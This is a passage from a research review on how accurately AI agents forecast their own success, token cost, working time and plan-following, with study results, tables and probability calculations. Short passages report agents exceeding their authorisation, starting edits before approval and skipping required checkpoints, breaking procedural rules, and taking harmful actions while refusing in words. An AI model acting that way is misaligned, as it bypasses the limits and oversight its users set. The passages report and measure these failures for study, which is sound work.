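Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors and reported 70% confidence, then 65%. It switched to searching for the Nobel laureate, then combined the clues, and its confidence fell to 55%. The next page it opened was about the right man, and its confidence rose to 85%. The early scores were for searches that the agent later abandoned, so they were only weakly related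 to how the run would end.

Li and colleagues counted the switches by searching the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On BrowseComp, one of their three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches that human readers marked. The correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, and had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

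This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The steps after the last switch are also the closest to the end, and confidence might become more accurate for that reason alone. A comparison with command-line tasks provides separate support. Commands change files, which makes an approach harder to abandon, and agents switched much less often in these tasks. Their confidence halfway through was more informative, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

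Low confidence is a much better sign of failure at the end of a run than halfway through. Suppose a company flags every research run with confidence below 80%. Of the runs flagged halfway through, 68% would fail, barely more than the 62% of all runs that do. Of the runs flagged at the end, 95% would have failed, but only 46% of all failed runs would be flagged. Li and colleagues also compared making the agent pause and rethink when its confidence was low mid-run with letting it finish and starting again if its final confidence was low. Starting again gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps. Low final confidence could also be a reason to hand the question to a person.

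The agents' final confidence tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but it was still too high overall. It averaged 65%, down from 77% at the halfway point, while about 31% of the runs that Li and colleagues analyzed at the halfway point succeeded.

### Hard tasks or failing attempts?

Nearly all the AUROC values above come from comparing runs of different tasks, so a model can score well by recognizing which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, using about 154,000 recorded runs in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. When they pooled the runs, more than 99.93% of the comparisons between a success and a failure involved different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached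 an AUROC of up to 0.945.

They then tested programs that read the beginning of a run to predict its outcome. Comparing attempts by the same model at the same task, these programs scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run. By the researchers' estimate, stopping runs early would pay off only if that figure reached about 0.84 to 0.93. These were separate monitoring programs, so the result does not directly measure self-forecasts. (A later section reports how training changes those.)

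If agents making early forecasts mostly just recognize hard tasks, a predictor that needs less computation may do as well. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a statistical predictor that read only the problem statements of SWE-bench Verified tasks and reached an AUROC of 0.786. None of the forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected before the work began scored above 0.64. However, Kaddour and colleagues used different, harder tasks, and the predictor, unlike the agents, had learned from the results of earlier tasks.

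### How many tokens will it take?

The cost of running an agent depends mainly on how many tokens it uses. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast their token use on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agent could inspect the code and try commands before forecasting, and it had to give a separate estimate for each stage of the work.

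The models' forecasts of their token use correlated only weakly with actual use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation. All eight models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens, for which their forecasts stayed low even when actual use reached millions of tokens.

Forecasting also used tokens. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it, and Sonnet 4.5 used 32% as many. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it, and their forecasts were no better than those of the other models.

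Input tokens are hard to predict because the agent sends its history to the model again with every call. If the first call contains $L$ tokens, each call adds $g$ tokens to the history, and the run takes $n$ calls, the total input is

$$nL + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If an agent's first call uses 10,000 input tokens and each later call uses 2,000 more than the one before, a run of 20 calls uses 580,000 input tokens and a run of 40 uses 1,960,000. An agent that expects to make 20 calls but makes 40 therefore underestimates its input by more than a factor of three. Providers charge less for text the model has already processed, but Bai and colleagues found that this repeated text was still the largest part of the bill for Sonnet 4.5.

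The number of calls depends on what the agent finds and partly on chance. When Bai and colleagues ran each task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases the difference was 30-fold. But chance probably isn't the main reason for the low correlations, because the researchers averaged token use over the four runs. Human experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take a programmer also predicted token use poorly. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

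An estimate of a run's cost can improve with each call, as more of the run becomes visible. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical program on records of earlier runs to update its estimate in this way, without asking the agent anything. The program is based on the repetition described above. If one stretch of work adds 5,000 tokens to the history and 30 calls follow, those tokens add 150,000 to the number billed later. The program predicts how much each stretch will add and how many calls remain, then combines the two.

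They compared it with the agent's own forecasts. The table shows the average error in tokens on SWE-bench Verified, first for forecasts of the whole task made before it starts, then for forecasts of the remaining part made after each call.

| Agent and forecaster | Before the start | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, forecasting itself | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast by TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |
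| Qwen3.8-27B, forecasting itself | 221,000 | 173,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, forecast by TokenCast | 192,000 | 124,000 |

Some of the improvement is automatic, because less work remains to predict as a run goes on. But TokenCast's error fell much further than the agents'. Before a run started, TokenCast had little or no advantage. On average over all the models and tasks, it was slightly worse than the best of the four competing methods before the start, and 28% better once calls had finished. Evidence from the current run was therefore more useful than records of earlier runs, but the agents made little use of it.

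The most useful evidence during a run was the size of the last call's input, the number of items left on the agent's plan, and the number of calls that had made no progress. An agent can find the last two in its own history. It often can't see its token count unless the software around it supplies one, and supplying it is not enough to make the agent's forecasts accurate. Lin and colleagues added a running total to every question and asked for a range for the remaining cost. On SWE-bench, in runs that succeeded, the ranges contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the ranges were too low more often than too high. In the simulated warehouse, projecting the agent's average spending rate forward was often as accurate for money as asking the agent.

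The agents' ranges were also too narrow. Ouyang and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the total 90% of the time. Before the task began, the agents' ranges contained it 52.7% of the time. TokenCast's did so 82.0% of the time, but they were about twice as wide. A user who wants to know the largest likely bill needs the wider range.

An agent's own cost estimate is most useful for a new kind of task that has no records yet. Without such records, TokenCast's error in predicting the remaining cost was 47% larger than the agent's. After TokenCast had learned from 20 tasks of the new kind, its error was 15% smaller than the agent's.

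### How long will it take?

How long an agent takes depends on things that task descriptions leave out, such as the speed of its hardware. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of writing 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a fast data center processor and 20 seconds on a home computer. A model's training data includes a great deal about how long tasks take people, but the model has no direct information about its own speed or how much time has passed while it was writing.

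Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds each of 68 short tasks would take them. GPT-5's typical estimate was six times too high and GPT-4o's nearly four times too high. Two small open models typically guessed too low, and their guesses had no reliable relationship to the actual times. The models seemed to base their estimates on how difficult a task sounded. In 11 pairs, the task labeled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that tasks lasting ten minutes had taken 30 seconds.

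In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) studied the same question with much newer agents on 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to building software. They asked for each forecast in one session and timed the work in another.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median time taken | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
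| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Typical error | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

These agents did give higher forecasts for longer tasks, typically 8 to 13 times as high when one task took ten times as long as another. Sol's main problem was that its forecasts were consistently about three times too high, and a user could correct much of that by dividing them by three. The studies above on predicting success used models older than Astra and Fable 5.1, so they don't show whether the newest agents are still as overconfident about succeeding.

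An earlier test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows that a model can appear to predict its own working time well just by giving about the same estimate for most tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from scratch, and both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of them. Opus looked well calibrated because it took 85 minutes on average, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were four times too high.

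Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long, so the models were not just giving human working times as their own. Letting Opus 5 and Sol read the documentation, and then try things out in the working environment, did not make their forecasts consistently better, and it made Sol's longer. This suggests that missing details of the task were not the only problem.

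A run can give an agent the information about time that it lacks, if the run leaves a written record. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long a finished run had taken. When Sol's history included timestamps, its typical answer was wrong by 7%. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues to the time, Sol's answers were wrong by a factor of five, and those of Astra and Fable 5.1 by a factor of about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from short exam questions.

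Even the history may not be enough to predict how long a single slow command will take. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a coding agent waiting for a large program to compile. Nobody can tell from the command how long this will take, but the compiler could report that it is on file 40 of 66. The agent doesn't see this count because the surrounding software has switched off the progress counter and the agent has kept only the last lines of the output.

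An agent that can check a clock can meet a time target even if it is poor at forecasting how long it will work. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, although its forecasts of how long it would need were typically wrong by a factor of nearly three. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that they could classify, the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to wait until the time was up.

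## Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

A declared plan lists the actions an agent intends to take, which a forecast of success or cost does not. It is the most common forecast of several actions that researchers can compare with a run. Agents often depart from their plans. In a comparison of three models on four sets of tasks, they carried out every declared step in order in 12% to 68% of runs. Agents usually do what they say when they state a single decision and act on it immediately.

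Agents write plans to guide their work, so a plan can serve its purpose even if it doesn't accurately predict what the agent does. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plans saved in open-source projects most often cover implementation steps, the files involved, and testing. It did not establish whether the plans improve the work. Two of the three agent systems evaluated in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* left no explicit plan in their records, so nobody could score how well they followed one.

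### Comparing the plan with the run

Oota and colleagues tested three open models on household tasks in ALFWorld, website tasks in Mind2Web and WebArena, and software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote a plan, which then went into the prompt of an ordinary agent loop. Nothing forced the model to follow it. After each run of up to 24 actions, a program checked whether the planned steps occurred in order, allowing other actions in between.

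In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put two pillows on a sofa. It planned to carry one there and then go back for the other. When it found both on an armchair, it tried to take them together, but it had to put down the first before returning for the second. The attempted shortcut doesn't count as a failure to follow the plan, because the agent still carried out the planned steps in order.

The table shows the percentage of runs that preserved the whole plan, averaged over three repetitions.

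| Tasks | Model | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 |
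| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three of the benchmarks. That range excludes WebArena and Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The WebArena figures are the least certain, because the paper's text describes shorter plans and higher preservation rates than its table does.

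Agents carried out longer plans in full less often in every row, but most of this drop would occur even if they followed each step equally well, because a plan counts only if every step matches. If each step has the same independent chance of matching, and each range of lengths is represented by its midpoint, DeepSeek-V4's 36.7% for shorter plans on ALFWorld implies a per-step match rate of about 80%, and its 21.4% for longer plans implies 79%. This implied rate changes by less than three percentage points in ten of the twelve rows. The exceptions are Qwen and Gemma on ALFWorld, where it falls from about 80% to 70% and from 86% to 63%. The limit of 24 actions may have cut off some of their longer plans, and longer plans may also come from harder tasks.

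Two people judged whether 100 of the ALFWorld runs had preserved their plans, and they agreed on only 71. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program's judgments matched each person's about equally well (0.31 and 0.34). The percentages in the table are therefore rough, and small differences between models mean little.

Carrying out a plan isn't necessarily evidence of self-knowledge either. One agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine, and then did so. Another model given the same task would probably have written much the same plan. To show an own-model advantage, an experimenter would have to find that an agent's plan matches the agent's runs better than another model's plan for the same task does. It would also help to compare the plan with runs in which the agent never saw it.

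### Software that enforces a plan

Oota and colleagues also built four programs that control the order of the work instead of leaving it to the model. The predefined program has the model follow a fixed plan. The sequential program lets the model revise the remaining steps after each result, and the hierarchical program divides the task into subgoals and delegates them to worker agents. The search program has the model write up to four plans, carries out each one from a fresh start, and has a model judge choose the best run. The table shows the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed under each arrangement.

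| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 5.8 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48.0 | 3.8 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Predefined program | 55.6 | 4.8 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Sequential program | 63.3 | 5.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Hierarchical program | 84.0 | 4.1 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Search program | 91.8 | 5.7 | 40.0 | 58.0 |

The largest improvement, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, came from a search program that tries several plans and has a judge choose the best result. Extra attempts don't explain all of the improvement, because the models completed 12 to 38 percentage points fewer ALFWorld tasks when they made three ordinary runs without a plan and the same judge chose among them. The search program only works in environments it can reset.

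A plan would predict the agent's actions most reliably under the predefined program, because the agent can't reorder or replace the steps. The program had mixed effects on success. DeepSeek-V4 did better with it than with an unenforced plan on ALFWorld, but ten points worse on WebArena. On ALFWorld, Qwen's success rate went from 54% to 55%, while Gemma's rose from 15% to 52%. Depending on the model and the task, a developer who wants predictable actions may have to accept more failures.

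The models often left even enforced plans unfinished. Under the predefined program, the three models completed 86% to 93% of their planned steps on ALFWorld, but finished the whole plan in only 54% to 73% of tasks. Hierarchical plans had 10 to 13 steps on average, and the models finished every step in 30% to 41% of tasks. With the hierarchical program, DeepSeek-V4 finished the whole plan in only 37% of tasks but succeeded at 84%, so in at least 47% of tasks it succeeded without completing every planned step.

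How good a plan looked was a poor predictor of whether it would work. A model judge rated the ALFWorld plans without seeing their outcomes, and its ratings correlated with success at no more than 0.18 for any model and type of plan. The models also showed no detectable ability to choose the type of plan that suited a particular task. Randomly reassigning each model's choices among the tasks left its success rate about the same.

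### Plans written by someone else

Liu and colleagues studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent that got its plan, if it had one, from its instructions. An agent that skips a step of such a plan has failed to follow an instruction, but it hasn't made a wrong forecast, because it never predicted that it would take the step. The study still helps explain why agents depart from plans, because the researchers could change the plan and observe how the agent's behavior changed.

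The experiments used SWE-agent, an open coding agent, with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan had four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. Of the seven other settings, one had no plan and one repeated the standard plan every five steps. The rest removed a phase, added one, or changed the order. Each run received a compliance score from 0 to 1, which is the geometric mean of three scores for how many planned phases occurred, how many occurred in order, and whether the agent added others. Under the standard plan, an agent that reads the code, patches it and stops gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1 on these, for an overall score of 0.63.

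Devstral-small almost always went through the four phases in order, though it often added work outside the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. The DeepSeek models added little extra work but often omitted phases or changed their order.

Without a plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. But each also fixed some bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan, from 11 for DeepSeek-R1 to 34 for GPT-5 mini. Chance explains many of these. When the researchers repeated the standard setting three times, each model had the same outcome every time for only 58% to 81% of bugs. Among the bugs with consistent outcomes, each model fixed between 4 and 16 without the plan that it could not fix with it. In these cases, the models following the plan had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing the patch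 to satisfy it. Without an instruction to write the test, they skipped it and wrote a correct patch.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents do worse with a poor, incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, apparently because it relied on that phase to find mistakes in its patches. DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker support for the conclusion, because the model broke down both when the plan lost a useful step and when it gained a harmless one. It produced malformed tool calls on 349 of the 497 bugs when the plan left out reproduction, and it had the same kind of breakdown on 413 when the plan added a final summary of the changes.

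Reminding agents of the plan every five steps helped more consistently. It raised the success rate of all four models, though it raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers attribute the gains to agents spending less time on irrelevant subgoals, such as exploring unrelated folders.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran a similar test with the agent's own plan. Their software asks the model for a plan at the start, lets it update the plan with a tool, and shows it the current version at every turn. Compared with the same software without planning, this raised the success rate of weaker models, which kept working long enough to attempt an edit. Stronger models succeeded about as often but at lower cost, because they did less redundant checking after an edit. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of writing a plan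 from that of seeing it repeatedly, and the published gains are in success and cost, not in how closely the agents followed their plans.

### One decision ahead

Wang (2026) studied one-step plans in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*. Models played Texas Hold'em poker, and Wang compared the decision each model stated with the action it then took. Each model reasoned in writing, wrote a line beginning with "DECISION", and gave its action in a separate format that the game could read.

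A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch with the action in 26.4% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 decisions it could read. When Wang used the explicit decision line instead, the rate fell to 0.7%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it fell from 22.0% to 1.8%. Most of the apparent gap came from the program, which took the last option mentioned as the model's choice. It would misread "I could call here, but raising is stronger" if a later phrase mentioned calling again. Software that matches free-text plans with actions can make similar errors, so part of the gap between plans and runs may also come from the matching.

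If an agent carried out each step of a plan as reliably as Haiku carried out its stated poker decisions, it would follow a five-step plan in full in about 97% of runs. None of the models in Oota and colleagues' study came close to that, even with plans of four or five steps. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but a stated poker decision has a clear advantage as a forecast. The model acts on it in the same reply, before any new card, test result or web page can arrive.

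Even within one reply, what a model says and what it does don't always agree. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call in response to a harmful request. In 8.57% of them, the model took the harmful action while refusing or objecting to it in words. The share was 50% for Llama-4-Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1.

An agent's stated rule is a worse forecast of its actions than its stated decision. In a second experiment, Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify staying in, its rule for choosing an action, and its decision. In one hand it estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7%. Under its own rule it should have raised, but it called, explaining that its hand was marginal. Haiku misapplied the rule in this way 218 times, and 99.5% of those errors were too cautious. A reader who predicted its play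 from the rule would therefore have expected too many raises. In a later comparison, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

An agent can also be undecided when it starts thinking about what to do. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and measured how likely it was to choose each of the four possible moves if it had to answer immediately.

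In the first tenth of its reasoning, the model gave the move it would eventually make a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a random choice. In the last quarter, that probability was 0.92. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model announced its choice, its preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier.

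How reliably a model can predict even its next action therefore depends on when someone asks. Late in the model's reasoning, the next action is nearly fixed. But when the model writes a ten-step plan, it hasn't begun the reasoning that will lead to most of those steps or seen the results that reasoning will take into account.

### Why agents depart from their plans

An ordered match counts every departure from the plan the same way, whether or not the agent had a good reason for it. The agent may have learned something that made a planned step useless, or found a better route. It may instead have lost track of the plan, fallen back on a way of working it learned in training, or run out of actions before it finished.

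One ALFWorld run shows how a plan can allow for new information. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. It planned one route in case the tomato was in the fridge and another in case it was on the countertop. It looked in the fridge first, then took the tomato from the countertop. A plan with only the first route would have been wrong at that point. The agent then heated the tomato twice but never took it to the garbage can, so it did not complete the plan.

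Habit is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can remove the plan and see what the agent does without it. With no plan, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce a bug before patching it, and it kept to that order when Liu and colleagues told it to patch first. This could also be good judgment, since reproducing a bug first helps confirm what needs fixing. The experiment shows where the agent's preference came from, but not whether the new order would have been better.

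GPT-5 mini's departures from its plans look more like adaptation. It skipped reproduction mainly on easier bugs, where the description often contained enough information to find the fault. A fixed habit would not vary with difficulty, although the model could have learned one habit for easy bugs and another for hard ones.

If an agent skips a phase because it has forgotten a plan buried under 50 steps of error messages, reminding it of the plan should make it complete more phases. This happened with DeepSeek-V3 but not with the other three models, so forgetting probably wasn't the main reason for their departures. Evidence from real projects also suggests that many departures are consistent rather than occasional. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined the files of standing instructions that developers keep for coding agents and found that most violations involved instructions that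 agents essentially never followed. Average compliance with instructions about the development process was 34%, and the median was zero. When an agent always ignores an instruction, its behavior is easy to predict once someone has measured it.

It is harder to tell whether an agent left its plan because of new information or simply changed course. Suppose an agent leaves its plan after a test fails. An experimenter could rerun the agent several times from the step just before the departure, with the test failing in some runs and passing in others. The failed test explains the departure if the agent leaves the plan only when the test fails, but not if it leaves just as often when the test passes. Neither Oota and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran this experiment, so their results can't show what share of departures were justified.

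Checking whether the agent succeeded doesn't answer that question either. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule despite a perfect score for the result. Many of the breaches were minor, such as sending a message and calling a tool at the same time, but others could matter, such as doing arithmetic without the required calculator. *AgentLens* (2026) includes more serious departures from prescribed workflows. In at least 15 of 32 reviews of coding agents, the agents had skipped or merged steps (one went from step 2 directly to step 8), started edits or tests before getting approval, or failed to stop at a required checkpoint.

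Users who delegate a task may not notice such departures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents can depart from a user's expectations. The users considered the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice.

### Asking for the next actions as a forecast

All the plans above also served as instructions or guides for the work. A cleaner test of prediction would be to ask an agent partway through a run to list its next actions, keep that list out of its history, and count how many it predicted correctly. Very few experiments come close to this, and none of the studies discussed here reports such a score.

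The closest is the training method of Yu and colleagues. They add an instruction to the agent's history that asks for its next actions, and train the model to produce the actions that actually followed. However, they report whether this helps the agent complete tasks, not how accurate the lists are. They also train the forecasts only on successful runs, so what the model learns is

$$\Pr(a_t,\dots,a_{t+K} \mid h_t, Y=1)$$

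where $Y=1$ means that the run succeeds. This can be far from what the agent is likely to do. Suppose that after a failed test the invoice agent edits the configuration half the time and succeeds in 20% of those runs. In the other half it returns to `invoice.py` and succeeds in 80%. Among successful runs, the share in which it edited the configuration is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2$$

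A perfectly trained forecaster of this kind would give a 20% chance that the agent edits the configuration, although the real chance is 50%. Its forecast would be much too low for someone who wanted a warning about that edit.

Yu and colleagues varied how far ahead agents had to predict their actions. On simulated science tasks, agents trained to predict the current action and the next two did better than those trained to predict the next four, though both did better than agents trained without forecasts. The researchers attribute this to later actions depending increasingly on results the agent has not yet seen. The finding fits the expectation that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, but the experiment measured how useful the forecasts were for training, not how often they came true.

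Other developers use a separate model to predict what an agent will do. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), a second model predicts a web agent's future actions and whether the run will succeed or fail. The developers instruct it to be more tentative about the later part of the run.

Researchers could compare such an observer with the agent in any environment they can copy. They could fork each run, ask both in one copy to predict the agent's next five actions, and check the predictions against what the agent does in the undisturbed copies. Scoring each prediction separately would give more credit to a forecaster that misses only the fifth action than to one that is wrong from the start.

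## How does a long run change the behavior being forecast?

An action many steps ahead is hard to forecast because the agent doesn't know what its tools will return in the meantime, and its own choices vary by chance. Its behavior may also drift, changing as the run gets longer even though the instructions stay the same. In recent experiments, newer models mostly kept to their goals when they started with a clean history, but several abandoned them when the history already contained drift by a weaker model.

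### Where the error comes from

Suppose the invoice agent has to forecast, before it starts, whether it will edit the configuration file at step 60. As before, a test fails in 30% of runs. Early in a run, the agent edits the file only after a failed test, and then only half the time, so it forecasts 15%. But by step 60 it edits the file after 80% of failed tests, so the true chance is 24%.

Let $A = 1$ if the agent makes the edit and $A = 0$ if it doesn't, and let $c$ be its forecast. Let $q$ be the chance of the edit given the history at step 60. At the start of the run nobody knows what $q$ will be, but it has an average, $\bar{q}$. The expected Brier score is then

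$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-A)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[q(1-q)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(q) + (c-\bar{q})^2$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$, here 0.048, reflects chance in the agent's choice, since it edits the configuration after some failed tests and not after others. $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is 0.134 and comes from not knowing whether the test will fail. In a real run it would also include variation from the agent's earlier choices, which affect what it sees later. The last term, 0.008, comes from the drift that the forecast left out.

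Most of the score comes from the unknown test result, and the only way to fix that is to ask again later in the run. Drift adds little to the score, but it pushes every such forecast in the same direction. Someone who relied on the 15% forecast would expect 15 edits in 100 runs and see 24.

### Ten steps and fifty

If each step matches the forecast with an independent probability of 0.95, the chance that every step matches is

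$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

for ten and fifty steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete without a mistake. With a probability $p$ per step, the chance of a perfect record falls to $s$ after about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. At 0.95 it falls to one half after about 14 steps, and at 0.99 after about 69.

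The 8% is the chance that the whole list is right, assuming the steps are independent. Under that assumption, the fiftieth action would match the forecast 95% of the time, as often as the first. In a real run the steps are not independent, because a departure from the forecast at step 10 changes the history from which the agent chooses step 11. If the invoice agent opens the tax table instead of `invoice.py`, its next few actions will probably differ from the forecast too.

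Runs also differ in how predictable they are. Suppose half of them involve a simple bug, where each step matches the forecast 99% of the time, and the other half a difficult one, where each step matches 91% of the time. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all fifty steps match is now about 31%, nearly all of it from the simple bugs. The runs that still follow the forecast at step 40 would seem unusually predictable, because most runs with difficult bugs would have diverged from it by then.

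The same effect complicates the evidence on whether agents become less reliable within a run. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. He later concluded that this chance declines as a task goes on. Both claims come from comparing short tasks with long ones, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a comparison can't determine how the chance of failure changes within a task. When tasks differ in difficulty, the chance can appear to decline even if it is constant or rising within every task.

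Zhao cites a finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ended in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% predicted under independence. Zhao's own analysis of one release of METR's data rejects a constant or falling average chance of failure for five frontier models, but it relies on assumptions that the data can't verify. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Tasks that take people equally long may also differ in difficulty for an agent, which would produce a similar pattern. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

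### Do longer runs vary more?

Repeated runs of the same task can diverge very early by chance. In Mehta's tests on questions that required looking up documents, Llama 3.1 70B's runs first diverged at the second action on about half of the questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, this happened on 4% to 6% of questions. Those runs were only about five steps long, so they don't show what happens over hundreds of steps.

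In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each task at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias and variance. The error is bias if an agent's attempts to fix a software bug all fail the same test, and variance if they fail different tests. The share of error due to variance grew with the number of actions the agents took.

Harder bugs take more actions, which alone could explain this result, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same bug, separating those with more actions than the median from those with fewer. The longer attempts had a larger share of variance, although both groups scored about the same. So an agent's longer attempts at a bug vary more in their results, and the agent can't know before starting whether an attempt will be long. But the study measured which tests the code passed, and two runs can pass the same tests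 after very different actions.

Some misconduct recurs much more regularly. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents do only what they are allowed to do, and ran each task four times. Each model's rate of overstepping hardly changed between repetitions, with a standard deviation below 0.02. If an agent overstepped at least once on a task, it did so in about 83% to 86% of that task's repetitions on average. Someone who had watched one run could therefore forecast the others fairly well, but an agent attempting the task for the first time has no earlier run to go on.

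### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named a word at every turn and asked for the running total. Each turn required only a lookup and an addition, with no planning, but the chance that Qwen3-32B had made no mistake fell below half within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined, even though a turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right.

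To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at that turn, so length alone did little to reduce their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, meaning that the model continues the patterns in its own history, including patterns of mistakes. An error rate estimated from the first few turns would therefore be too low for later ones.

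Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this self-conditioning effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. They may instead work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Most current agents are built on reasoning models, so this simple kind of self-conditioning is probably less of a problem for them.

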